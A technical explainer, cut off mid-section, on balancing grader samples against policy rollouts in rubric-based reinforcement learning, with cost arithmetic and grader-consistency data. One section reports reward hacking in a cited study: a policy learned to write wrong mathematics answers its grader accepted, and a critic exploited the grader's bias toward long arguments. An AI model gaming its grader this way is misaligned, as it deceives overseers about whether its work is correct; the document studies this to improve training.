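# Splitting compute between grader samples and policy rollouts in rubric-based reinforcement learning

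## How rubric rewards are computed and what they cost

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. The model writes several answers to a question, an outside process gives each one a score (the reward), and training adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a program can produce the score by checking the final number or running tests on the code. Medical advice and research reports can't be checked this way, and Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* attributes the popularity of a newer approach, training on rubrics, to this limitation.

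Each training question (the prompt) comes with a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as "mentions calling emergency services". The model being trained is the policy, and an answer sampled from it is a rollout. The term "rollout" also covers the full run of an agent that searches the web before it answers. A second language model, the grader (papers often call it the judge), marks which criteria an answer meets. Its decision on one criterion for one answer is a verdict.

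A grader may give different verdicts when it grades the same answer twice. Averaging several verdicts reduces this noise, but each verdict uses compute that could instead go toward sampling more answers from the policy and grading each once. Anyone training on rubrics with a fixed compute budget has to choose between the two, and that choice depends partly on how verdicts are converted into a reward.

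### From verdicts to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe two ways of doing it. Under explicit aggregation the grader judges each criterion separately, returning 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here vⱼ is the verdict on criterion j, wⱼ is that criterion's weight, and the sums run over all K criteria in the rubric. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with different numbers of criteria, which range from 7 to 20 in the rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues. They had language models write the rubrics from reference answers and label each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. They set the weights for these labels by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Pitfall criteria describe mistakes to avoid but are worded positively, so an answer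 earns the points by avoiding the mistake.

Under implicit aggregation, the grader receives the whole rubric at once, including the importance labels, and returns a single rating from 1 to 10 rather than a separate verdict for each criterion. The training program then rescales the rating to between 0 and 1.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter open model (Qwen2.5-7B) with GPT-4o mini as the grader, and the implicit form did best overall. Compared with training on ratings given without a rubric, it raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. They found the explicit sum easier to control but brittle. It is hard to tell from this whether separate verdicts are worth the extra compute, because the explicit runs also depended on the four hand-picked weights. Explicit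 aggregation is still more relevant to repeated sampling, because it has individual verdicts to repeat.

(The explicit formula does not force a separate call for every criterion. A grader can return all K verdicts in one reply, which is cheaper and may change the verdicts.)

A small rubric from *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the arithmetic. The prompt asks what to do if someone has chest pain. The rubric's four criteria are worth 2, 2, 2 and 1 points once the pitfall about unsafe medication is reworded as a positive criterion. Suppose the policy writes four answers and the grader returns the verdicts below.

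| Criterion | Weight | Rollout 1 | Rollout 2 | Rollout 3 | Rollout 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises immediate emergency evaluation | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions calling emergency services | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids unsafe medication instructions | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions red-flag symptoms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | | 7/7 = 1.00 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| Advantage | | +1.39 | +0.28 | −0.28 | −1.39 |

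### From rewards to an update

A reward of 0.57 may be good for a hard question and poor for an easy one, so the training program needs something to compare it with. An older method, PPO, trained a second large network to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which most rubric-based training now uses in some form. The policy writes a group of G rollouts for the same prompt, and the group's own average serves as the comparison. Each rollout then gets an advantage:

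Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, r̄ is the group's mean reward and s is the group's standard deviation. In the chest-pain group the mean is 0.64 and the standard deviation 0.26, which gives the last row of the table. Some implementations differ slightly. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, compare each rollout with the mean of the others in its group, which only multiplies every advantage by G/(G − 1).

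The program assigns a rollout's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in it. It then changes the policy's weights to make tokens more likely if their rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with larger advantages in either direction having a stronger effect. To keep the update small, a clip removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

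The updated policy then generates new rollouts, which the grader also has to score. Bhattarai and colleagues point out that grading costs money at every step, while a rubric costs money only once.

GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. If all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, even though generating and grading it used compute. This is called a silent group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation also makes the advantages larger when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because the standard deviation is then small.

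A change in a single verdict can shift these advantages substantially. Suppose rollout 3 in the example tells the reader to "get medical help right away". A grader could reasonably say that this does or does not mention calling emergency services. If it says yes, rollout 3's reward rises from 4/7 to 6/7 and its advantage goes from −0.28 to +0.53, so the update makes that answer more likely instead of less likely. Rollout 2's advantage falls from +0.28 to zero, even though its text and verdicts haven't changed. Averaging eight verdicts on that one criterion would give a value between 0 and 1 and steadier advantages, but it would take eight grader calls.

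### Counting the calls

With one call per criterion, the number of grader calls in a training step is

calls = P × G × K × m

where P is the number of prompts in the step, G the rollouts per prompt, K the criteria per rubric and m the number of rubric passes per rollout. A rubric pass is one verdict on every criterion for one rollout. Each further pass adds one more independent draw of every verdict, that is, one more grader sample.

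With 32 prompts per step, 8 rollouts per prompt and 10 criteria per rollout, grading each criterion once takes 32 × 8 × 10 = 2,560 grader calls per step. Sampling each verdict eight times raises that to 20,480. Over 600 steps, the totals are about 1.5 million calls with one sample per verdict and 12.3 million with eight.

Real rubrics can be longer than this. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) also train with 32 prompts and 8 rollouts per prompt, and take one verdict per rollout and criterion. On medical questions they needed about 7,700 requests per step, or about 30 criteria per rollout. Sampling each verdict eight times would have taken roughly 62,000 requests.

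*RubricEM* (2026) trains a web-research agent with the same 32 by 8 layout but makes only 256 scoring calls per step, because each call returns every score for one rollout. It makes another 32 calls to write new criteria. Comparing rollouts in pairs takes more calls, since 8 rollouts form 28 pairs. *MatrixReward* (2026) uses 112 calls per group when it judges each criterion separately for each pair, and 28 when one call covers the whole rubric.

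However, the number of calls is a poor measure of compute. In *MatrixReward*, a grader call used 2,408 tokens on average when it returned all the decisions for a pair and 2,321 when it returned only one. Nearly all of these tokens were common to both kinds of call, presumably the prompt and the two answers.

### What a rollout and a rubric pass cost

Call the cost of one rollout a. It includes generating the answer and the answer's share of the update, in which the accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) run the text through the policy again and compute the weight changes. Call the cost of one rubric pass b. A training step then costs

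P × G × (a + m × b) = P × G × a × (1 + mρ)

where ρ = b/a is the price ratio, the cost of a rubric pass divided by the cost of a rollout. With ρ at 0.05, going from one pass to eight raises the cost of a step by a third. With ρ at 1 it raises it four and a half times.

Answer length affects a most, because the policy writes one token at a time, followed by the size of the policy. Reasoning that the policy writes before its answer counts in full. Yazdani and colleagues allow responses of up to 32,768 tokens and remove the reasoning before grading, so longer reasoning increases the compute for each rollout but not for the rubric pass. For agents, tool calls also add to a, and *RubricEM* permits ten per rollout.

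The value of b depends on how much the grader reads and writes and on how large a model it is. The grader used by Yazdani and colleagues, GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off, wrote 6 tokens per verdict and read 1,137 on average for a medical question. At thirty such requests per answer, it reads about 34,000 tokens to mark one answer. *RubricEM* gives prices for Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly cheap grader, of $0.50 per million tokens read and $3.00 per million written. At those rates, a request of this size costs about 0.06 cents. The 2,560 calls in the worked example cost $1.50 per step, or $900 over 600 steps, and taking eight samples per verdict raises the total to about $7,200. If the grader wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, all of these costs would be about three and a half times as high.

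Grader size can matter even more. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy once with each of two graders. The first, an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts, took 24.98 hours in total to grade. The second took 2.33 hours. It was a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a small classifier that read the verdict from the model's internal activations, without the model writing anything.

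Long answers raise the cost further when each call grades one criterion, because the grader has to reread the whole answer every time. *RubricEM* puts its grading cost 60–70% below that of DR Tulu, an earlier research agent trained with one-criterion calls, even though DR Tulu's grader was cheaper per token. The extra cost is usually smaller than the number of calls suggests, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) attributes this mostly to the grader having to write something for every criterion either way. It found that judging criterion by criterion cost 1.82 times as much as judging the whole rubric at once with one grader, Luna, and 1.56 times as much with a DeepSeek model at list prices. Prompt caching also reduces the difference, because the provider stores the processed start of a repeated prompt and charges less to read it again. Without caching, the ratios would have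 been 2.36 and 1.83.

Repeated samples should get that discount too, since their prompts are identical. The formula above counts every pass at full price, so it somewhat overstates the cost of repetition for a grader with long prompts and short outputs. It is about right for a grader that reasons at length, because caching doesn't discount output tokens.

Published runs rarely give enough detail to calculate ρ, but *RubricEM* comes close. Its main run reserved 10,368 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours for 1,432 steps of 256 rollouts, or about 0.03 GPU-hours per rollout. Assuming an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a rollout costs a little under 6 cents. Reading a trajectory of the maximum length, about 27,000 tokens, costs about 1.3 cents, and a 1,000-token reply costs another 0.3 cents. The price ratio is therefore about 0.3. With a separate call for each of ten criteria, the ratio would have been about 2.4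 before any cache discount. Both ratios could easily be off by a factor of two, since most trajectories are presumably shorter than the maximum and the GPU-hours include idle time.

### Money, accelerator time and waiting time

Renting a grader from a provider costs money but uses none of the renter's own accelerators, while running one locally uses accelerator-hours that could have gone to the policy. In both cases, training may also have to wait for the verdicts. Bhattarai and colleagues report that grader calls dominate the elapsed time of their training steps even with 32 grading workers in parallel. For Yazdani and colleagues, who sent eight requests at a time, grading took up more than half of a typical step.

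Much of this waiting is avoidable, because grading can run while other work goes on. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) measured step times against a baseline with simple rule-based rewards. Grading with a language model after all the rollouts had finished added 79.9% to the step time. Overlapping grading with generation cut the increase to 43.5%, and a faster grader brought it down to 7.7%. Some rollouts take much longer than the rest, so there is usually time to grade the early ones before the last ones finish. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reports that scoring each response as soon as it is complete shortened the reward stage by about 85%.

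Overlap also explains why, in the comparison by Xie and colleagues, the large grader used 10.7 times as much grading time as the small one, yet the whole run took only 1.26 times as long (a little over 11 hours against a little under 9). The total run time therefore understates how much more compute the large grader used.

Running grading alongside the policy update does not remove every bottleneck. In *RubricEM*, grading took about five minutes per step and ran during the update, but outside services could not answer requests fast enough to keep the GPUs busy, so the main run gave up half of its 32 GPUs after a week. In a run like that, extra grader samples use up the scarce capacity of those services, while GPU time is plentiful. Grader samples and policy rollouts should therefore be compared by how much they use of whichever resource limits the run, which may not be money.

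### What the same budget can buy

There are three ways to use additional compute. Drawing more grader samples per verdict makes the rewards of the existing rollouts less noisy. Generating more rollouts per prompt gives the policy more attempts to learn from and more attempts to compare each one with. The third option is to keep the group size the same and train on more prompts per step, or for more steps.

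Bhattarai and colleagues train with 64 prompts and 32 rollouts per prompt, on rubrics of 5 to 10 criteria. They grade a whole rubric in one call. If they used a separate call for each of ten criteria, they would need 20,480 calls per step. The worked example with eight samples per verdict uses the same number of calls to grade 256 answers eight times each instead of 2,048 answers once.

The other 1,792 answers add a cost that depends on the price ratio. At a ratio of 0.3, a rollout with eight rubric passes costs 3.4 times as much as generating and training on it without grading, and a rollout with one pass costs 1.3 times as much. The budget for 8 rollouts with eight passes each would therefore cover about 21 rollouts with one pass each, or about 47 at a ratio of 2.4. If the savings went to more prompts instead, with groups of 8 and one pass per rollout, the step could grow from 32 prompts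 to about 84 at a ratio of 0.3 and about 190 at 2.4. Whether 21 rollouts graded once teach the policy more than 8 graded eight times depends on how often a second verdict would differ from the first, and on how much the rollouts in a group differ from one another.

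## What repeated grader samples can and cannot correct

A grader's reward can differ from the correct one for three reasons, and extra samples help with only one of them. Let Rᵢ be the reward that a careful expert would give answer i using the same rubric. The reward from one rubric pass is then

rᵢ = Rᵢ + h + dᵢ + eᵢ

The term eᵢ is random variation that changes each time the grader marks the same answer and averages to zero over infinitely many calls. The term h is an offset that all answers to the prompt share, and dᵢ is systematic error specific to each answer, which recurs in every call.

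Averaging m rubric passes divides the variance of eᵢ by m but leaves h and dᵢ unchanged. GRPO already removes h by subtracting the group mean, which contains the same offset, but it cannot remove dᵢ.

In the chest-pain example, suppose the grader wrongly marks all four answers as giving unsafe medication instructions. Every reward falls by 2/7, and so does the mean, so the advantages stay the same. Suppose instead that the grader is too strict about red-flag symptoms and never gives that point. Only rollouts 1 and 2 had earned it, so only their rewards fall. Rollout 2 drops from 5/7 to 4/7, level with rollout 3, and the policy no longer learns to prefer it to rollout 3. So when verdicts are yes or no, a grader that is equally strict with every answer can still cause answer-dependent error.

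Graders differ a lot in strictness. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had several models rate the same answers from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a mean of 9.58 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a mean of 7.64. Some of that difference would cancel within a group, but a grader that scores almost everything near 10 has little room to separate good answers from very good ones. A strict grader can also mark down strong essays more than weak ones, as in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. On a set of learner essays, human raters put 36.3% of their ratings in the top two levels, while none of the three language-model graders put more than 4.2% there.

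More samples also leave the expected reward unchanged. If the grader says yes to a criterion with probability q, one verdict has expected value q, and so does the average of eight verdicts or eight hundred. Only the variance changes, from q(1 − q) to q(1 − q)/m. A single sample is already an unbiased estimate of the grader's long-run verdict, which may or may not be the correct one. (The formal result on reward bias belongs with the best split of a fixed budget.)

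For an answer that really does meet the criterion, the expected squared error of the averaged verdict is

(1 − q)² + q(1 − q)/m

If the grader is right 80% of the time on a given pass/fail judgment, averaging eight independent samples cuts the expected squared error of the grade from 0.20 to 0.06, and adding more samples brings it closer to 0.04. If the grader is right only 40% of the time, eight samples cut the error from 0.60 to 0.39, and more samples cannot bring it below 0.36.

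### From agreement to variance

Papers usually report how often repeated calls agree, which is easy to convert. Two independent calls disagree when one says yes and the other no, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q), exactly twice the variance of a verdict. Therefore

verdict variance = (1 − agreement rate) / 2

The formula also holds for averages over many verdicts, including a mixture of stable and unstable ones.

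The most direct measurement of grader consistency on rubric criteria comes from *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on mathematics problems with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, as the grader. Xie, Zhao and colleagues graded 10 fixed solutions from training 10 times each with the same prompt. The verdicts agreed at a rate of 0.983, which gives a verdict variance of 0.0085. If the reward is the mean of ten equally weighted verdicts with independent errors, its noise has a variance of 0.00085 and a standard deviation of about 0.03.

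Short or unevenly weighted rubrics are noisier. The general multiplier is the sum of the squared weights divided by the square of their sum, which is 13/49 for the chest-pain rubric. With the same grader, scores on that rubric would have a noise standard deviation of just under 0.05. Rollouts 2 and 3 differed by 0.14, so a single grading pass would usually rank them correctly.

These figures rest on a small sample of ten solutions, or perhaps 66 distinct verdicts, since solutions in the wider study averaged between six and seven criteria. Xie and colleagues don't state their agreement formula. If 0.983 is the share of verdicts that match the most common one, rather than the rate at which pairs agree, the variance could be almost twice as large.

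The independence assumption is also doubtful, because their grader marked every criterion in one call. If it misreads a step of the solution, several verdicts may go wrong together. When the random errors on any two criteria have correlation c, the noise variance of the reward becomes

(s² / K) × (1 + (K − 1)c)

where s² is the verdict variance and K the number of criteria. With ten criteria and s² = 0.0085, a correlation of 0.2 raises the standard deviation from 0.03 to about 0.05. If the errors were perfectly correlated it would be 0.09, the same as for a single verdict. Additional passes still divide the whole variance by m, since a misreading in one call does not carry over to a separate one. Correlated errors therefore make a second full pass more useful than the simple calculation suggests.

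An average agreement rate also doesn't show how noise is distributed across verdicts. A rate of 0.983 could mean that every verdict is slightly unstable, or that 3.4% of verdicts are coin flips and the rest never change. In the second case, most rewards would have no noise, but the reward for an answer with one coin-flip criterion out of ten would have a standard deviation of 0.05.

### Averaging and majority voting

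Majority vote is another way to combine several verdicts on the same criterion, and it gives the answer full credit or none. Voting changes the expected reward as well as the variance. If one call is right with probability q, the majority of three is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q).

| Chance that one call is right | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
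| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated grader samples reduces errors on a criterion if the grader is usually right about it, but makes a wrong verdict more likely if the grader is usually wrong. Someone running the training can't tell which case applies without correct labels, because samples from a grader that is right nine times in ten agree with each other as often as samples from one that is wrong nine times in ten.

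With few samples, averaging can produce less error than majority voting even when the grader is usually right. If a grader is right 80% of the time and is sampled three times, the expected squared error is 0.093 with averaging and 0.104 with voting, because voting discards the information in a two-to-one split. With nine samples, voting is better, with an error of 0.020 compared with 0.058 for averaging. If the grader is right only 40% of the time, nine samples give an error of 0.39 with averaging and 0.73 with voting.

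The choice between averaging and majority voting also depends on why the grader's verdicts vary. The chest-pain answer that says "get medical help right away" arguably half-meets the criterion about calling emergency services. If the grader marks the criterion as met in 60% of samples, averaging gives the answer about 1.2 of the 2 points, less than an answer that names the emergency number. A majority vote with enough samples would give both answers the full 2 points, so the reward would not favor the clearer one. Averaging seems the safer default for training, where partial credit is useful.

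Setting the grader's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next token, has a similar effect to voting. If the grader outputs only yes or no, it always gives the more probable verdict, which is also the result a majority vote converges to as the number of samples grows. The match is only approximate if the grader writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning it produces at temperature zero may not lead to the most probable verdict.

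### How repeatable graders are

Most of the evidence on repeatability comes from pairwise comparison, in which the grader picks the better of two answers, and it applies only loosely to rubric criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports two small checks on such criteria. In the first, Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text, graded a set of chemistry answers five times on yes-or-no criteria. About 3% of its verdicts changed at least once. A verdict that changes in five passes splits four to one or three to two, so two passes disagreed on an average of 1.2% to 1.8% of verdicts, close to the figure from Xie and colleagues. In the second check, two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna agreed on 71 of 82 verdicts on criteria with several ordered levels. More levels leave more room to disagree, and Luna runs at a fixed temperature of 1.

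Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three older open models three times each on several tasks. The task closest to grading a rubric criterion was a yes-or-no judgment of whether a summary is consistent with its source. On this task, agreement between runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. Converting alpha to an agreement rate requires knowing how common each label is, but with two labels the disagreement rate is at most about half of 1 − alpha. The same models were less consistent when comparing pairs of chatbot conversations, and Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases.

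Ayyagari's data set is the largest, with ten runs of each comparison at temperature zero and a fixed model version. The main grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared answers from ten models with a baseline answer on 500 prompts from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2, two sets of open-ended requests. Two runs of the same comparison disagreed about 5% of the time on both sets. Across graders, the rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.71% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so one grader's rate is a poor guide to another's. All the runs went through one cloud platform. Ayyagari suspects several causes, including rounding differences when the provider processes requests in batches, but did not isolate them. The rates may be slightly low because the provider may sometimes have returned a stored reply instead of computing a new one. A stored reply adds no information, so anyone paying for repeated samples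 should check for this.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini to compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the grader's own majority. If every question had this same minority share and there were no ties, two calls would disagree 23.5% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because the flips were concentrated in some questions. Yagubyan made the test hard by deliberately choosing pairs of similar quality, and shuffled their order between trials, so any preference for the answer shown first adds to the flips. At temperature zero, the minority share fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

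| Source and grader | Decision | Calls per item | How often two calls disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues (step-wise rubrics), GPT-OSS-20B | Rubric criterion, yes or no | 10 | 1.7% |
| *Decision Models*, Jev | Rubric criterion, yes or no | 5 | 1.2–1.8% |
| *Decision Models*, GPT-5.6 Luna | Rubric criterion, several levels | 2 | 13% |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier, Qwen3-32B | Summary label, yes or no | 3 | At most 11% |
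| Haldar and Hockenmaier, Llama 3.1 70B | Summary label, yes or no | 3 | At most 34% |
| Ayyagari, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pairwise comparison | 10 | 4.9–5.3% |
| Yagubyan, two GPT models | Pairwise comparison | 50 | At most about 24%, ignoring ties |

For the yes-or-no rows, the verdict variance is half the value in the last column. Verdicts seem to be more consistent on clear yes-or-no criteria than on pairwise comparisons, presumably because the question is narrower, but the rubric figures come from small samples, and one of them comes from a classifier. They are also weak evidence about long agent runs, where the grader has far more text to search.

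Both pairwise studies found the instability concentrated in a minority of items. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard, the verdict changed across ten runs in only 12.5% of comparisons, and in those, two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time. In three-quarters of these unstable comparisons, more than one run differed from the majority, so most were close calls rather than occasional errors. In Yagubyan's data, each grader gave the same verdict every time on about three questions in ten, and on another three in ten, more than 20% of its verdicts differed from its majority verdict.

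Ayyagari also found that the noise mostly averaged out over a whole benchmark. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, the top model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten runs. Averaging helps less within a single reinforcement learning update, because GRPO compares perhaps eight answers to one prompt.

### How much voting improves accuracy

Sampling a grader repeatedly makes its verdict more stable but not necessarily more accurate, because the majority verdict may be wrong. To measure stability, Yagubyan checked how often a vote of a given size matched the same grader's 50-trial majority. One trial matched 86.6% of the time, three matched about 90%, and reaching 95% took 11. On the less stable half of the questions, reaching 90% took 15 trials, and even 50 were not enough for 95%.

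Haldar and Hockenmaier compared votes with human labels. On the summary task, taking the majority of three runs raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two labels) from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama 3.1, from 69.8% to 72.3% for a DeepSeek-R1 model, and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen3-32B. With sampling switched off, so that the grader always gave the same answer, balanced accuracy was 58.4%, 69.3% and 79.2%, slightly below the average single sampled run in each case.

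On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for models that score responses, ensemble scoring has reached 85.8% accuracy, 13.5 points above the baseline. The prompt also included task-specific criteria, so only part of the gain is due to repetition.

The best evidence on rubric criteria comes from Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* They built RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 cases, each with a long output, one criterion and a human label for whether the output meets it. The outputs are research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens, and records of coding agents' work, which average about 49,400. Scores are balanced accuracies averaged over types of criterion. Of the 18 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on reports, at 94.7, and GPT-5.4 scored highest on coding, at 89.4. Human annotations averaged 94.5 on reports and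 90.5 on coding against the final labels, so the top graders were about as accurate as the people. GPT-OSS-20B, the grader from the step-wise study, scored 85.6 on reports and 72.3 on coding.

Peng and colleagues ran six models nine times at temperature 1 on a fifth of the benchmark and measured how majority voting changed the models' scores.

| Grader | Reports, 3 votes | Reports, 9 votes | Coding, 3 votes | Coding, 9 votes |
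|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.4 | +0.7 | +2.3 | +2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.9 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +4.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | +0.8 | +0.9 | +1.1 | +2.8 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.6 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.2 | +0.8 | +1.7 | +2.9 |

On reports, using nine votes instead of one gained less than one point. On coding the gains were larger, and most of them came within three to five votes. GPT-OSS-120B ended up worse than with a single vote because, as Peng and colleagues found, it gave the wrong verdict in more than half of its nine runs on 19.8% of the coding criteria. On those criteria, a single call was right 10.5% of the time, a vote of three 6.5% and a vote of five 4.4%. A vote of nine was right 0% of the time by construction, because the same nine runs were used to select the criteria.

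For two weaker graders, changing the prompt mattered more than adding votes. An instruction to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5 points on coding and Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8, though it lowered Kimi K2.6 by 9.2. A new prompt changes q itself, which repetition cannot do. (Putting several criteria into one call also changes q, and on coding it usually did so for the worse.)

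The step-wise study allows a rough estimate of how much of a grader's error is random. Its grader agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of 664 verdicts, so the expected squared error of one verdict, measured against the human labels, is 0.107. Random variation accounts for 0.0085 of that, or about 8%. The other 92% would remain no matter how many samples were averaged. The two figures come from different numbers of solutions, and some of the disagreements are probably the humans' mistakes, but the values don't need to be precise to show that most of the error is systematic for a grader this repeatable.

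### Errors that different graders share

If repeating one grader leaves its systematic errors in place, the extra calls could go to different graders instead. This helps only to the extent that the graders make different mistakes.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested this with three language-model graders from different vendors and two classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. For each classifier, it took the 12 most confident wrong verdicts from each of seven data sets and compared them with the language models' verdicts on the same items. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. This baseline accounts for shared strictness because it uses how often each grader gives the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. For the Decider, the figures were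 86.5% and 47.9%. Larger models from the same three vendors still repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors.

Pooling the graders didn't help either. The median verdict of a jury was never significantly more accurate than the best single grader in it.

Some of these shared errors may not be errors. Among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. The graders may agree on one reasonable reading while the label records another. That would still be a problem for someone who wants the policy to follow the human reading, but rewording the criterion might fix it more easily than adding another grader.

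In RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding, which is low but probably more than chance would produce. If overlap means shared errors as a fraction of all the errors that either grader made, the observed overlap is around three to four times that of independent graders with roughly these error rates, which would be about 4% on reports and 7% on coding. The graders also tended to make different kinds of errors on coding, where GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements and the other two often overlooked missing steps.

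The two results are therefore compatible. Strong graders share more errors than chance would produce, especially confident errors, but each also makes many of its own. A second grader could correct some of these, but a second sample from the same grader could not. The jury results suggest that the improvement is small in practice, partly because a weaker grader also adds its own mistakes.

### A training run with eight votes per answer

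Published training runs mostly take one verdict per criterion. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) is an exception. It samples its grader eight times for every rollout and averages the votes, so six favourable votes give a reward of 0.75. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The grader was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which judged without a rubric whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct.

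Repeated samples can help more in this design than in most rubric training, because each answer gets a single verdict and there are no other criteria to average out the noise. If the grader accepts an answer half the time, the reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 with one vote and 0.18 with eight. Eight votes also allow nine reward values instead of two, which makes silent groups rarer. Kenton and colleagues say they repeat the grading to smooth the reward signal. Their main comparison varies the training method but always uses eight votes, so it can't show how much the seven votes beyond the first contributed.

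In the baseline, where the grader saw only the question and the answer, the reward kept rising during training while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. The policy had learned to write wrong answers that the grader accepted. Averaging eight votes did not prevent this, because it gives such an answer a reliably high reward.

Kenton and colleagues got better results by changing what the grader read. They trained the same model to also act as a critic that argues against each answer, and showed the grader the critique before it voted. The grader then stayed accurate for much longer. The policy's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training on the known correct answers. The critic could also exploit the grader, which favoured long arguments. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and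 the critic won on almost every problem.

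## How grader noise enters a GRPO update

In the chest-pain example, changing one verdict on rollout 3 shifts the whole group's advantages because it changes both the mean and the standard deviation. The extra 2/7 in rollout 3's reward raises the group mean by a quarter of that, so rollout 3 gains 0.21 relative to the mean and the other three lose 0.07 each. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives rollout 1 an advantage of 1.07 instead of 1.39, and rollout 4 an advantage of −1.60 instead of −1.39.

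Training then moves the policy's weights along the gradient

g = (1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢuᵢ

where uᵢ is the gradient of answer i's log-probability, that is, the direction in which changing the weights makes that answer more likely fastest. Leaving the division aside for now, an error of size e in rollout i's reward adds (e/G)(uᵢ − ū) to the gradient, where ū is the group's average direction. The update favors that one answer at the expense of the others.

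An offset shared by the whole group has no such effect. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that the undivided gradient is, up to a constant factor, the average over all pairs of rollouts of

½(uᵢ − uⱼ)(rᵢ − rⱼ)

This expression contains only differences between rewards, so the offset cancels. Subtracting the mean removes little of the noise specific to each rollout. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives that a centered reward keeps (G − 1)/G of the original variance, which is seven-eighths in a group of eight.

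This noise does not push the policy in any consistent direction, though. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves this for REINFORCE, an older method that uses rewards without comparing them within a group. Noise that averages to zero leaves the gradient correct on average and adds at most a variance term inversely proportional to the number of rollouts. The same reasoning applies to GRPO without division by the group's standard deviation. With that division, it holds only approximately, because the noise also changes the standard deviation.

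### How the variance depends on rollouts and passes

A simple formula for the gradient's variance on one prompt needs four assumptions:

- The policy samples the G rollouts independently, and the update uses them before the weights change.
- The grader's random errors average to zero and are independent between rollouts and between passes.
- The squared length of uᵢ is uncorrelated with how far a reward lies from its average.
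- There is no division by the standard deviation, no clipping and no penalty for drifting from the reference policy.

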